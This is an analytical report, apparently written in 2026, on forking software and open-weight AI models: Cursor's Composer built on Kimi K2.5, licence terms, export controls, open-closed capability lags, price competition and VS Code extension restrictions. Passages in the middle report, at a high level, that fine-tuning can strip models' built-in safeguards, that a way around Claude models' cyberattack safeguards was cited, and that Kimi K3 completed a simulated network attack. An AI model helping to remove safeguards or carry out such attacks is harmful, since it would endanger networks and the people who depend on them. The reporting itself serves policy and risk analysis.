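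Agents will probably favour established names. Faulkner found that Claude had already learned how Next.js worked from the many documentation pages, tutorials and answers in its training data. Claude could also describe the old chardet in detail without being given its source code. A fork created after a model was trained is missing from that model's training data. An agent could still use such a fork, because forks usually accept the same commands as the original, but might never install one. This disadvantage should be smaller for agents that search the web before choosing, and should shrink as newer models learn about the fork.

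Researchers could test this by asking several agents to add fast temporary storage to the same program, without naming a product, and counting how often they install Redis and how often Valkey. Repeating the test with web search turned on would help separate what the agents learned in training from what they can look up. If they still mostly chose Redis, its name would be giving it an advantage even over Valkey, a fork with strong backers and many former Redis developers.

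A fork written mainly by agents may also have trouble reaching human users. Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, now bars projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. Maganti (2026), in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, argues that code is easy to host elsewhere but a community isn't, because GitHub gives projects a shared pool of accounts, habits and ways to be found. But developers who know about a fork can tell their agents to use it. A large employer could put that instruction in all its projects at once, moving many users to the fork without persuading each of them.

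## What does a copy of an open-weight model let its holder do?

Coding agents run on AI models, and anyone can download some of those models as freely as uv's source code. A company that has a dispute with the maker of an open-weight model can keep using its copy. But the download is a huge file of numbers, and improving them takes different work from improving a program.

### How does a model differ from source code?

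A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and uses the result to predict what text comes next. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, has about 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill about a terabyte, so running the model takes a powerful server.

A model's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them a little each time the model predicts a piece of text badly. After trillions of words, the model predicts well. The training text has shaped all the weights, but nobody can work out from the weights exactly which documents the developers used, how they filtered those documents or what else they tried.

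A programmer who dislikes a limit in uv can change the line of code that sets it. A model's behavior isn't set by individual lines like this, so someone who wants to change it usually has to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples, and then check that nothing else got worse.

| Task | With a program's source code | With a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Yes | Yes, on a large enough computer |
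| Pass on copies | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows it |
| Change its behaviour | Edit the relevant lines | Train it further and test the result |
| Find out why it does something | Read the code | Only partly, through experiments |
| Build it again from the start | Yes | No, without the data and training code |
| Adopt the maker's later improvements | Often possible one at a time | Usually means starting again from the new model |

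### What does the Open Source AI Definition ask for?

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition sets out what developers must share before they call a model open source. It starts from the same freedoms to use, study, modify and share that open-source software gives. Developers must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

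Developers of open-source AI do not always have to supply the training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, they must share whatever data they legally can and explain where to get data that is public or for sale. They may withhold private data such as medical records, but must describe it in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a similar set from its own patients.

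Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is a model's source code because it is how the model gets programmed, so a definition of open-source AI that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison because anyone can reliably rebuild Linux from its source code, while even a model's own developers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. It adds that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use the original data.

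The two sides mean different kinds of fork. Someone who wants a model to write better Python can start from the weights and add new examples, but removing a source of bias and retraining the model requires the original data or something very close to it. The Initiative also wants everyone to have the same ability to fork as the original developers, but developers who keep data private retain an advantage.

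Most makers of open-weight models fall far short of both standards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. An open-source licence does not make up for this. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that five of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had licences it approves, but warns that without the data and code, everyone else inherits the original developers' choices as defaults. If those developers filtered out most text in some language, for example, every fork starts out weak in that language, and the fork's developers may not know why.

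Some models are fully documented. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. When volunteers tested a draft of the definition, five older models passed, including Pythia and OLMo, while Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok failed. People who disagreed with the Swiss developers could change the list of sources and train a new version if they could get time on a supercomputer, whereas those who disagree with Moonshot can only alter its finished model.

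### How Cursor built a coding model on Kimi

The holder of a finished model can still achieve a great deal by altering it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also buys access to their models. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection became known only after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2.

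Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared three open-weight models from Chinese makers and chose Kimi K2.5 for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Kimi did best on a test of coding knowledge, but DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Cursor would therefore have had other plausible starting points if Moonshot had refused to cooperate.

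Cursor copied all 1.04 trillion weights and trained them further in two stages. In the first, the model learned from a large collection of text, most of it code. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at each coding task in a close imitation of Cursor's product, and the training program adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
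|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 improved most over Moonshot's original model on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles the tasks it trained Composer 2 for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, Composer 2 barely beat the score Moonshot had reported for the original model.

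Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300 chips and has described the computing power only in relative terms. According to The Decoder, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the training came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. Composer 2.5 started from the same copy of Kimi, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share of the computing power at 85 per cent. If Moonshot did the rest of the training each time, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

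The Open Source Initiative has argued that open weights mostly limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". Cursor's work went far beyond that, though few companies could afford to do the same. The shares understate what Cursor got from Moonshot because they leave out data collection and failed experiments.

Cursor does not need Moonshot's help to keep Composer running, but it did have a commercial arrangement. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a hosting company, as part of an authorised partnership.

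Cursor did not give its customers the freedom that Moonshot gave it. They can use Composer only through Cursor's products, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Permissive licences for ordinary software also let companies keep their modified versions closed.

### Why does a copied model age?

Weights don't degrade, so a copy of Kimi K2.5 will still give the same kind of answers in ten years if somebody maintains the software that runs it. But its training data ends at a fixed date, so it will lack information about later programming tools unless it can look them up. Users will also compare it with newer models. Further training can keep a copy useful for longer, and Cursor built two generations of Composer from one copy this way.

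Developers of a forked program can often keep up with the original by copying its fixes one at a time, but holders of a copied model rarely can. During training, Cursor sent its servers only the differences between successive versions of Composer, which came to a few gigabytes each. This worked because each weight in the new version had a counterpart in the old one. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, which don't correspond one-to-one with Composer's, so Cursor could not simply add its changes to K3 and would have to repeat its training on the new model.

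Cursor could reuse its methods, tasks and tests, though. It had already tried the first stage of its training on a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that better results in that stage led to better results after reinforcement learning. The maker of such a fork can therefore change suppliers by paying for another training run, which is expensive but much easier than inventing the method again.

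If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing weights, Cursor could keep improving its ageing copy, but it would probably fall further behind each year. To replace that copy, it would need to train a base model itself. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, who calls open weights "a nice first step" and argues that researchers also need "people, data, and compute".

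Cursor reached the same limit, writing in its announcement of a partnership with SpaceX that it had "been bottlenecked by compute". It began training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor (2026) on 14 August. Cursor reduced its dependence on other companies' base models by selling itself to a company with enough chips to train one.

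### What do licences ask of large users?

Some makers offer every user the same terms. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the ordinary MIT licence. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5".

IDC (2026) reported in June that Cursor's annualised revenue was near $2.6 billion. That is about $217 million a month, more than ten times that threshold. Composer 2 did not display the name at launch. Cursor's arrangement through Fireworks may have replaced this condition, but neither company has published the terms of the arrangement.

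Having to display a name is a small burden on a company, and it tells users whose work they depend on. Meta's licence for Llama 2 was much stricter. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that grew past that size later did not need one, so the condition applied only to a few giant companies that could already have been Meta's rivals.

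In the threshold model, a single large firm can make a threat to fork credible by paying to maintain the fork. A licence like Llama 2's lets the maker exclude such firms while the model still looks open to everyone else. Makers can also tighten their terms from one model to the next. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence. As with relicensing, the new terms do not affect people who already have K2.5.

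It is also uncertain how well makers can enforce these conditions. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright protects weights. If copyright does not protect them, a maker might have to rely on contract law, which could be hard to use against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

### Nobody can recall a released copy

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to Lawfare, advertised it as a model that any business could download and run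 regardless of borders. Z.ai could not switch off a copy that a business had downloaded, though a government could still forbid the business to use it.

The same fact worries people who study misuse. The Commerce Department's order cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and Anthropic was able to withdraw the models. Developers who release open weights can't withdraw the copies other people hold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, credit open-weight models with enabling research and widening access to powerful tools, but point out that users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing hacking skills, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

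There is now evidence that someone with a copy of an open-weight model could use it to attack a computer network, though the size of the risk is hard to estimate. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test in which American and British evaluators gave K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network. K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. A real network would have defenders, but an attacker could make many more than ten attempts.

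Supporters of open release can reply that criminals misuse closed models too, and that defenders get the same tools as attackers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a particular release adds to what attackers could already do. Most models released so far may have added little. But if a developer misjudges a very capable model, releasing a new version cannot fix the mistake, because attackers can keep the old one.

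A maker therefore has its best chance to limit the harm before release. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

Leaving knowledge out of a model should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone has to put the knowledge back. That is possible, since Composer shows that further training can greatly improve a chosen skill, but it takes money and expertise that many attackers lack. Leaving knowledge out also hinders defenders, who need some of it to test their own systems.

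Testing before release can also help. The American and British evaluators tested K3 while Moonshot could still have withheld its weights. A longer gap between such tests and the release would give outsiders more time to look for serious problems, and the only drawback for users would be a longer wait for their copy.

### What did US officials decide in 2026?

In July, the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, lists limits on government purchases and security warnings among the options. The previous year, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

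Much of this debate was about trade rather than safety. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, that is, training K3 on Fable's answers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Technology companies campaigned against a ban, and by September Mozilla had written that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

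A ban could have stopped a company like Cursor from building on Kimi, since officials know where to find Cursor and Fireworks, but it could not have removed the copies that attackers abroad already had. Khawam similarly argues that export controls on open weights can work only at the right chokepoints.

The White House chose voluntary testing before release for American models. Officials described the plan to technology companies on 4 August, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would cover only closed models with the strongest hacking skills. The plan exempted open models, whose makers would be least able to correct a mistake. The exemption made more sense while American open-weight models were less capable, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that they might face testing later if their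 abilities jumped.

The White House may have quickly changed its mind. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported on 13 August that the administration was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing framework after all. But the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the exemption still applies.

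Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their makers should have the same duties to reduce risk as the makers of closed models. Users who want to be able to leave would lose much less under these duties than under a ban. They might get a new model later, or without some of its abilities, but once its maker had published the weights, they could still keep and change their copy.

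## Do open-weight models restrain the companies with closed ones?

Customers of a closed model cannot fork it, but many could switch to an open-weight model that does similar work. If this possibility restrains Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it should lead them to charge less where open models are good enough, offer better terms (such as longer notice before they retire a model), or drop policies that customers dislike. Lower prices alone would not show this, because they could result entirely from models becoming cheaper to run.

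Leaving is easier here than in the threshold model. A company that sends its requests to a different model loses little if other companies stay where they are, so the network effect is close to zero and nobody has to organise a group. A hosting company can spread the upkeep over all its customers. The main obstacle is that the open model may do the work less well. If q is what a customer loses this way, the customer gains by leaving when

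d > s + q

where the harm d now includes any extra price. With a switching cost of 2, the limit is 2 for a customer whose work both models do equally well, and 10 for one who would lose 8 by using the weaker model. Closed companies should therefore feel the most pressure on routine work and the least on the hardest work.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open model matching it. The estimated lag depends on the tests, the dates and what counts as a match.

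The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it measured the time since the leading model was last not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because test scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the estimates. The average lag would have been six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

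In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. This implies that when the best closed model succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks, the best open model succeeds half the time at tasks of about 7 hours.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than 3 million public models, published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) on 30 November. The report put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

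*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a single index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
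|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average over every day from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task that agents can complete | 4.4 months |
| Reynolds | Combined leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | Best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Mozilla campaigns for open AI and Hugging Face's business depends on it, so both have a reason to make the gap look small. But their estimates are close to the other two, and the differences are mostly what the different methods would produce. A lag measured on the day an open model is released is at its shortest, because it grows each day until someone publishes a better one. Epoch AI's average includes those later days.

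### Where is the gap larger?

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also hold back some of their best ones, so the comparison can't include them.

The lag is longer for finding and exploiting security holes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open model for this work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open models. CAISI, the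 US government's testing centre, still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at this work than the strongest American closed models.

Buyers may also care about abilities that count for little in an average. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, a lead that means winning about 63 per cent of comparisons. In another test, models had to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (a token is roughly a word). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. A law firm that searches huge case files might find DeepSeek's open model useless, however well it does on other tasks.

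For other buyers there is no gap at all. In one test of designing web pages, GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5, according to 凤凰网.

### How many customers use open models?

In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached live products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

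Mozilla attributes the problem to a lack of tools for running open models rather than to the models themselves. Only 17 per cent of respondents complained about performance, while 27 per cent named the cost of computing and infrastructure, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent deployment. Mozilla has an interest in this conclusion, and developers who found a model too weak might have dropped it before trying to deploy it. But many of the complaints concern jobs that the owner of a closed model does for its customers. A company can pay a host to do them for an open model, though it then depends on the host.

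Download counts are a poor guide to how much models are used. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarising an earlier Hugging Face report, says that among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads. Those with more than 100 billion, which include the main rivals to closed models, account for only 1 per cent.

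OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, provides better evidence because it can count those requests. Tunguz found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models handled 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens he could assign to an open or closed model. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, although it could not confirm every licence.

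These figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or runs a model on their own machines. OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to compare models and switch, so its users probably respond to prices more than most companies do. The figures also measure tokens rather than spending. If open models cost 87 per cent less per token, a 69 per cent share of tokens would be only about 23 per cent of spending.

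### Why do buyers pay more for closed models?

That price difference comes from a study by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, which MIT Sloan summarises. Using OpenRouter's data, they found that open models achieved about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on release and soon narrowed the gap, yet closed models still handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent if customers had switched from a closed model whenever an open one was both better and cheaper. Nagle and Yue estimated that such switching across the whole market would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025.

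Switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information may have kept buyers with closed models. If so, the companies selling those models could charge more than a comparison with open-weight models would justify, and having a good alternative on the market did little to restrain them.

But some of those buyers may have had good reasons to stay. Nagle and Yue had to judge quality from test scores, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A customer who tried a higher-scoring open model on its own documents might have found it worse than the closed one. The price of a closed model also covers some things that open models lack. Mozilla lists security certification, compliance with American health-privacy law and a promise not to retain customers' data.

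Tunguz's more recent figure suggests that much of this reluctance has faded on OpenRouter, where open models' share of tokens rose from about a fifth to more than two-thirds. Open models improved over that time, and buyers learned more about them. Big customers of closed models may also have left OpenRouter to buy directly, which would raise the open share without anyone changing models.

Software has also made it easier to switch models. OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes tools that send each request to one of several models, including cheap open ones. A company using one of these tools can move its easiest work first and leave the rest where it is.

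### Did open models push closed prices down?

OpenAI's price cut of 30 July 2026 is the most useful case because it treated three models differently. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent. It left the price of Sol, the most capable, unchanged. This is the pattern to expect if open models compete mainly for routine work. List prices that summer ranged widely:

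| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $12, down from $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $1.20, down from about $6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | About $0.28, before DeepSeek's August increase |

OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), attributed the price cut to greater efficiency and did not mention open rivals. OpenAI's engineers had used Sol to cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent and to generate tokens over 15 per cent more efficiently. Even if those two gains multiply, they reduce costs by only about 30 per cent. The company also cited years of other improvements, but it presumably knew about most of them when it launched Luna only three weeks earlier. Falling costs probably made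 the cut affordable without fully explaining its size or timing.

Competition is the most likely explanation for the rest, but some of that competition came from other closed companies. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to lower its own prices, as both companies prepared to go public. OpenAI's announcement compared Luna's cost with that of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* names low-cost Chinese providers as a likely influence but adds that Microsoft was also promoting its own cheap models.

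Reporters gave open models more of the credit. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) said that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) said both companies were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Chinese rivals. It also cited Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic advertised as offering frontier intelligence at half the price of Fable 5. This suggests that the pressure may reach beyond the cheapest models, although Anthropic released a new model rather than cutting the price of the old one.

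On this evidence, open models probably contributed to lower prices for routine work in 2026, while the most capable closed models stayed expensive.

Some of this pressure might have existed even if DeepSeek and Moonshot had not released their weights, because a cheap closed rival can also take customers. Open weights matter most to customers who would not buy from the model's developer. An American bank that refuses to send its data to China can still run a Chinese model on its own servers or through an American host. Without the weights, the bank could not use that model, and OpenAI could charge it more.

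Companies with closed models can also withstand losing most routine work. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests, with the other 5 per cent perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same article, Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If each of the remaining requests cost 50 times as much as a routine one, that 5 per cent would account for about 72 per cent of spending.

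Such a division might last. The newsletter Interconnects argues that prices fall sharply once a permissively licensed open model can do a task, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If so, customers would get a low price for each kind of work some months after it first became possible, and closed companies would earn most of their money during those months.

### Have terms or policies changed?

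There is much less evidence here than for prices. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have adjusted rate limits and usage policies, but links the changes to newer models using far more tokens on long tasks. They are a response to costs and give no sign that either company feared losing customers to open models.

The clearest policy change is that some American companies have begun releasing weights again. Mozilla wrote in September that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks, and 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) says China's lead is forcing large American companies to release open models again. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. Customers gain another supplier, but one company's open model does not improve the terms on which another company sells its closed one.

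A fairer test would look at terms on which open models are already better, such as how long customers can keep using the same version. Anyone with a copy of an open model can use it for as long as they like, whereas the owner of a closed model can retire it. If open models restrain closed companies, those companies should promise longer notice before retiring models that customers could easily replace with open ones than before retiring models with no open equivalent.

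### Can independent hosts stop a price rise?

DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, only months after Yicai Global reported that a large discount would stay (*China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). Rai (2026) reported the increase on 13 August in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. According to Mozilla, output tokens cost 2.3 to 4.6 times as much from 16 August. V4 Flash would then cost about $0.64 to $1.29 per million output tokens, and at the upper end it would be more expensive than OpenAI's Luna.

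Ryu Ho-seung, an analyst at KB Securities, had expected a smaller increase. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* reports Ryu's prediction that DeepSeek would at most double its prices, because other companies could host the same open-weight models and charge less. The reasoning seems sound, and such hosts exist. Epoch AI, for example, tested one DeepSeek model through Fireworks and a Z.ai model through Together, two hosts independent of the models' makers.

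But hosts can limit only the part of a price that exceeds their own costs. Suppose a host needs to charge 3 to cover its costs and DeepSeek charges 1. DeepSeek can triple its price before it risks losing customers to the host. Its earlier prices may have been low enough to allow an increase that large. Ryu thought the company wanted to raise money for infrastructure.

Higher computing costs also affect every host at once, and a host that rents the same scarce chips cannot keep its prices down for long. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing was growing faster than supply, and that Tencent Cloud had already raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) three times. The fair test is whether hosts' prices for DeepSeek's models rose as much as DeepSeek's own. If they rose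 much less, customers could switch to a cheaper host, and DeepSeek's list price overstates what they had to pay.

Hosts offer more protection when the maker of a model goes out of business, blocks a customer or raises prices purely to increase its profit. A host can then keep selling the same model if the licence allows it. Customers of a closed model have no second supplier unless its owner appoints one.

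### What if the suppliers stop releasing weights?

Most of the leading open models come from a few Chinese companies. Eight of the models in OpenRouter's August top ten were open, and seven of those were Chinese-built, according to Mozilla. The American supply of open models partly depends on Chinese ones. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻.

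These companies compete hard, which helps customers for now. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares fell 40 per cent in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The food-delivery company Meituan has also entered the market with a large model, which it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. If only one of these suppliers stopped publishing weights, customers could move to another.

Companies that release open-weight models might all stop for the same reason, however. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate why companies open their models. It finds that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, so companies must be releasing weights mainly for longer-term advantages. A company may stop once it has won the users it wanted. Financial pressure could also make companies stop. Z.ai, for example, was at times worth more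 than $127 billion in 2026, but had only $106 million in revenue the year before.

Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its strongest models. Outsiders could use Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, only through Alibaba's service, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without the weights. In August, the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that quickly became one of the most popular on Hugging Face. Alibaba can therefore remain a leading open supplier by downloads without releasing an open model that competes with the best closed ones.

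Raschka's figures give an idea of what customers would lose if every Chinese company did the same. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers could keep using Kimi, but after a year without a better open release, it would be about 15 months behind.

The effect on prices would depend on the work. A company that uses an open model to sort customer emails would hardly notice, because a model that does this well today will still do it well next year. Hosts could keep selling access to that model, so closed companies could not charge much more than the hosts for the same work. For work that only newer models can do, customers would have no open alternative, and closed companies would compete only with one another.

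## Which parts of AI infrastructure cannot be copied, and what can be done about them?

Downloading Kimi's weights does not give anyone the machines to run them, the data to rebuild them or a way to reach customers. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in their 2023 working paper *Open (For Business)* that "open" AI therefore leaves power largely with the companies that already have these things. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their premise that AI, unlike ordinary software, relies on "specialized and costly resources", which a few large technology companies hold.

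Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend an AI system. But a company with ten thousand chips can do far more with a free model than a company with ten. Openness can also help the company that offers it. Meta released PyTorch and Google released TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building and training models. Outsiders who use them write add-ons that work with Meta's and Google's own systems, and learn skills that both companies look for when hiring.

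The argument goes too far if it means that open models change nothing, because they probably helped push down prices for routine work in 2026. It fits Cursor's history better, since Cursor built Composer from a free copy of Kimi, then sold itself to a company with enough chips to train a model from scratch. How much openness reduces concentrated power depends on whether people who leave can replace each thing they lack, and some things are much easier to replace than others.

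### VS Code without Microsoft's extensions

Microsoft publishes the core of its code editor, VS Code, under the MIT licence, and Cursor, Windsurf and VSCodium are all forks of it. Programmers rely heavily on extensions, which add features such as support for a programming language or a connection to a remote computer. Most people get them from Microsoft's Marketplace. The Marketplace's terms (Microsoft, 2025) allow people to use those extensions only with Microsoft's own products, and allow Microsoft to end anyone's access without notice "for any reason whatsoever".

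In April 2025 the C/C++ extension stopped working in the forks, and their users lost code suggestions and debugging for two of the most widely used languages. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, says that the extension's licence had limited it to Microsoft's products since 2020, but that Microsoft had largely not enforced this limit. In Cursor's *[SOLVED] C/C++ Extension*, the company told users that the latest versions of Microsoft's closed extensions for Python, C# and remote access had stopped working too. It promised to include open-source replacements in its next version.

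Microsoft says it publishes its extensions' source code whenever possible, and most of the extensions it lists have the MIT licence. It says it keeps others closed because they contain older proprietary code, connect to products it sells or belong to parts of the company with a different business model. These general reasons explain why Microsoft might not publish the C/C++ extension's code, but not why it would stop the finished extension from running in Cursor.

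One user in the forum thread *C/C++ Extension Usage Restriction Message Appears in Cursor* suspected Microsoft of trying to help Copilot, its own AI coding assistant. The timing fits that suspicion, because the clause had mattered little before AI editors became serious competitors. But Microsoft pays people to write the software, so it also had an ordinary commercial reason to stop supplying it free to a rival. The Eclipse Foundation, which offers a competing platform called Theia, accepts that Microsoft acted within its rights.

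### Can Open VSX replace the Marketplace?

The forks' main alternative is Open VSX, an extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Its software is open source, so a company can also set up its own registry. By April 2026, Open VSX had more than 12,000 extensions from over 8,000 publishers (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*). It supplied over 300 million downloads a month at that time, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX graduates to mature phase* later reported more than 600 million. Coding agents account for some of this growth, because one developer with agents can generate as much traffic as dozens of people without them.

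That traffic costs money, and the Eclipse Foundation now charges companies that build Open VSX into commercial products on a large scale. AWS, Google and Cursor were the first customers. Individual developers and open-source projects still use the registry for free. In the threshold model, one large sponsor could make a fork affordable for everyone else. With Open VSX, several large companies share the cost of a service that lets them operate without Microsoft's, and each would probably object if another tried to take it over.

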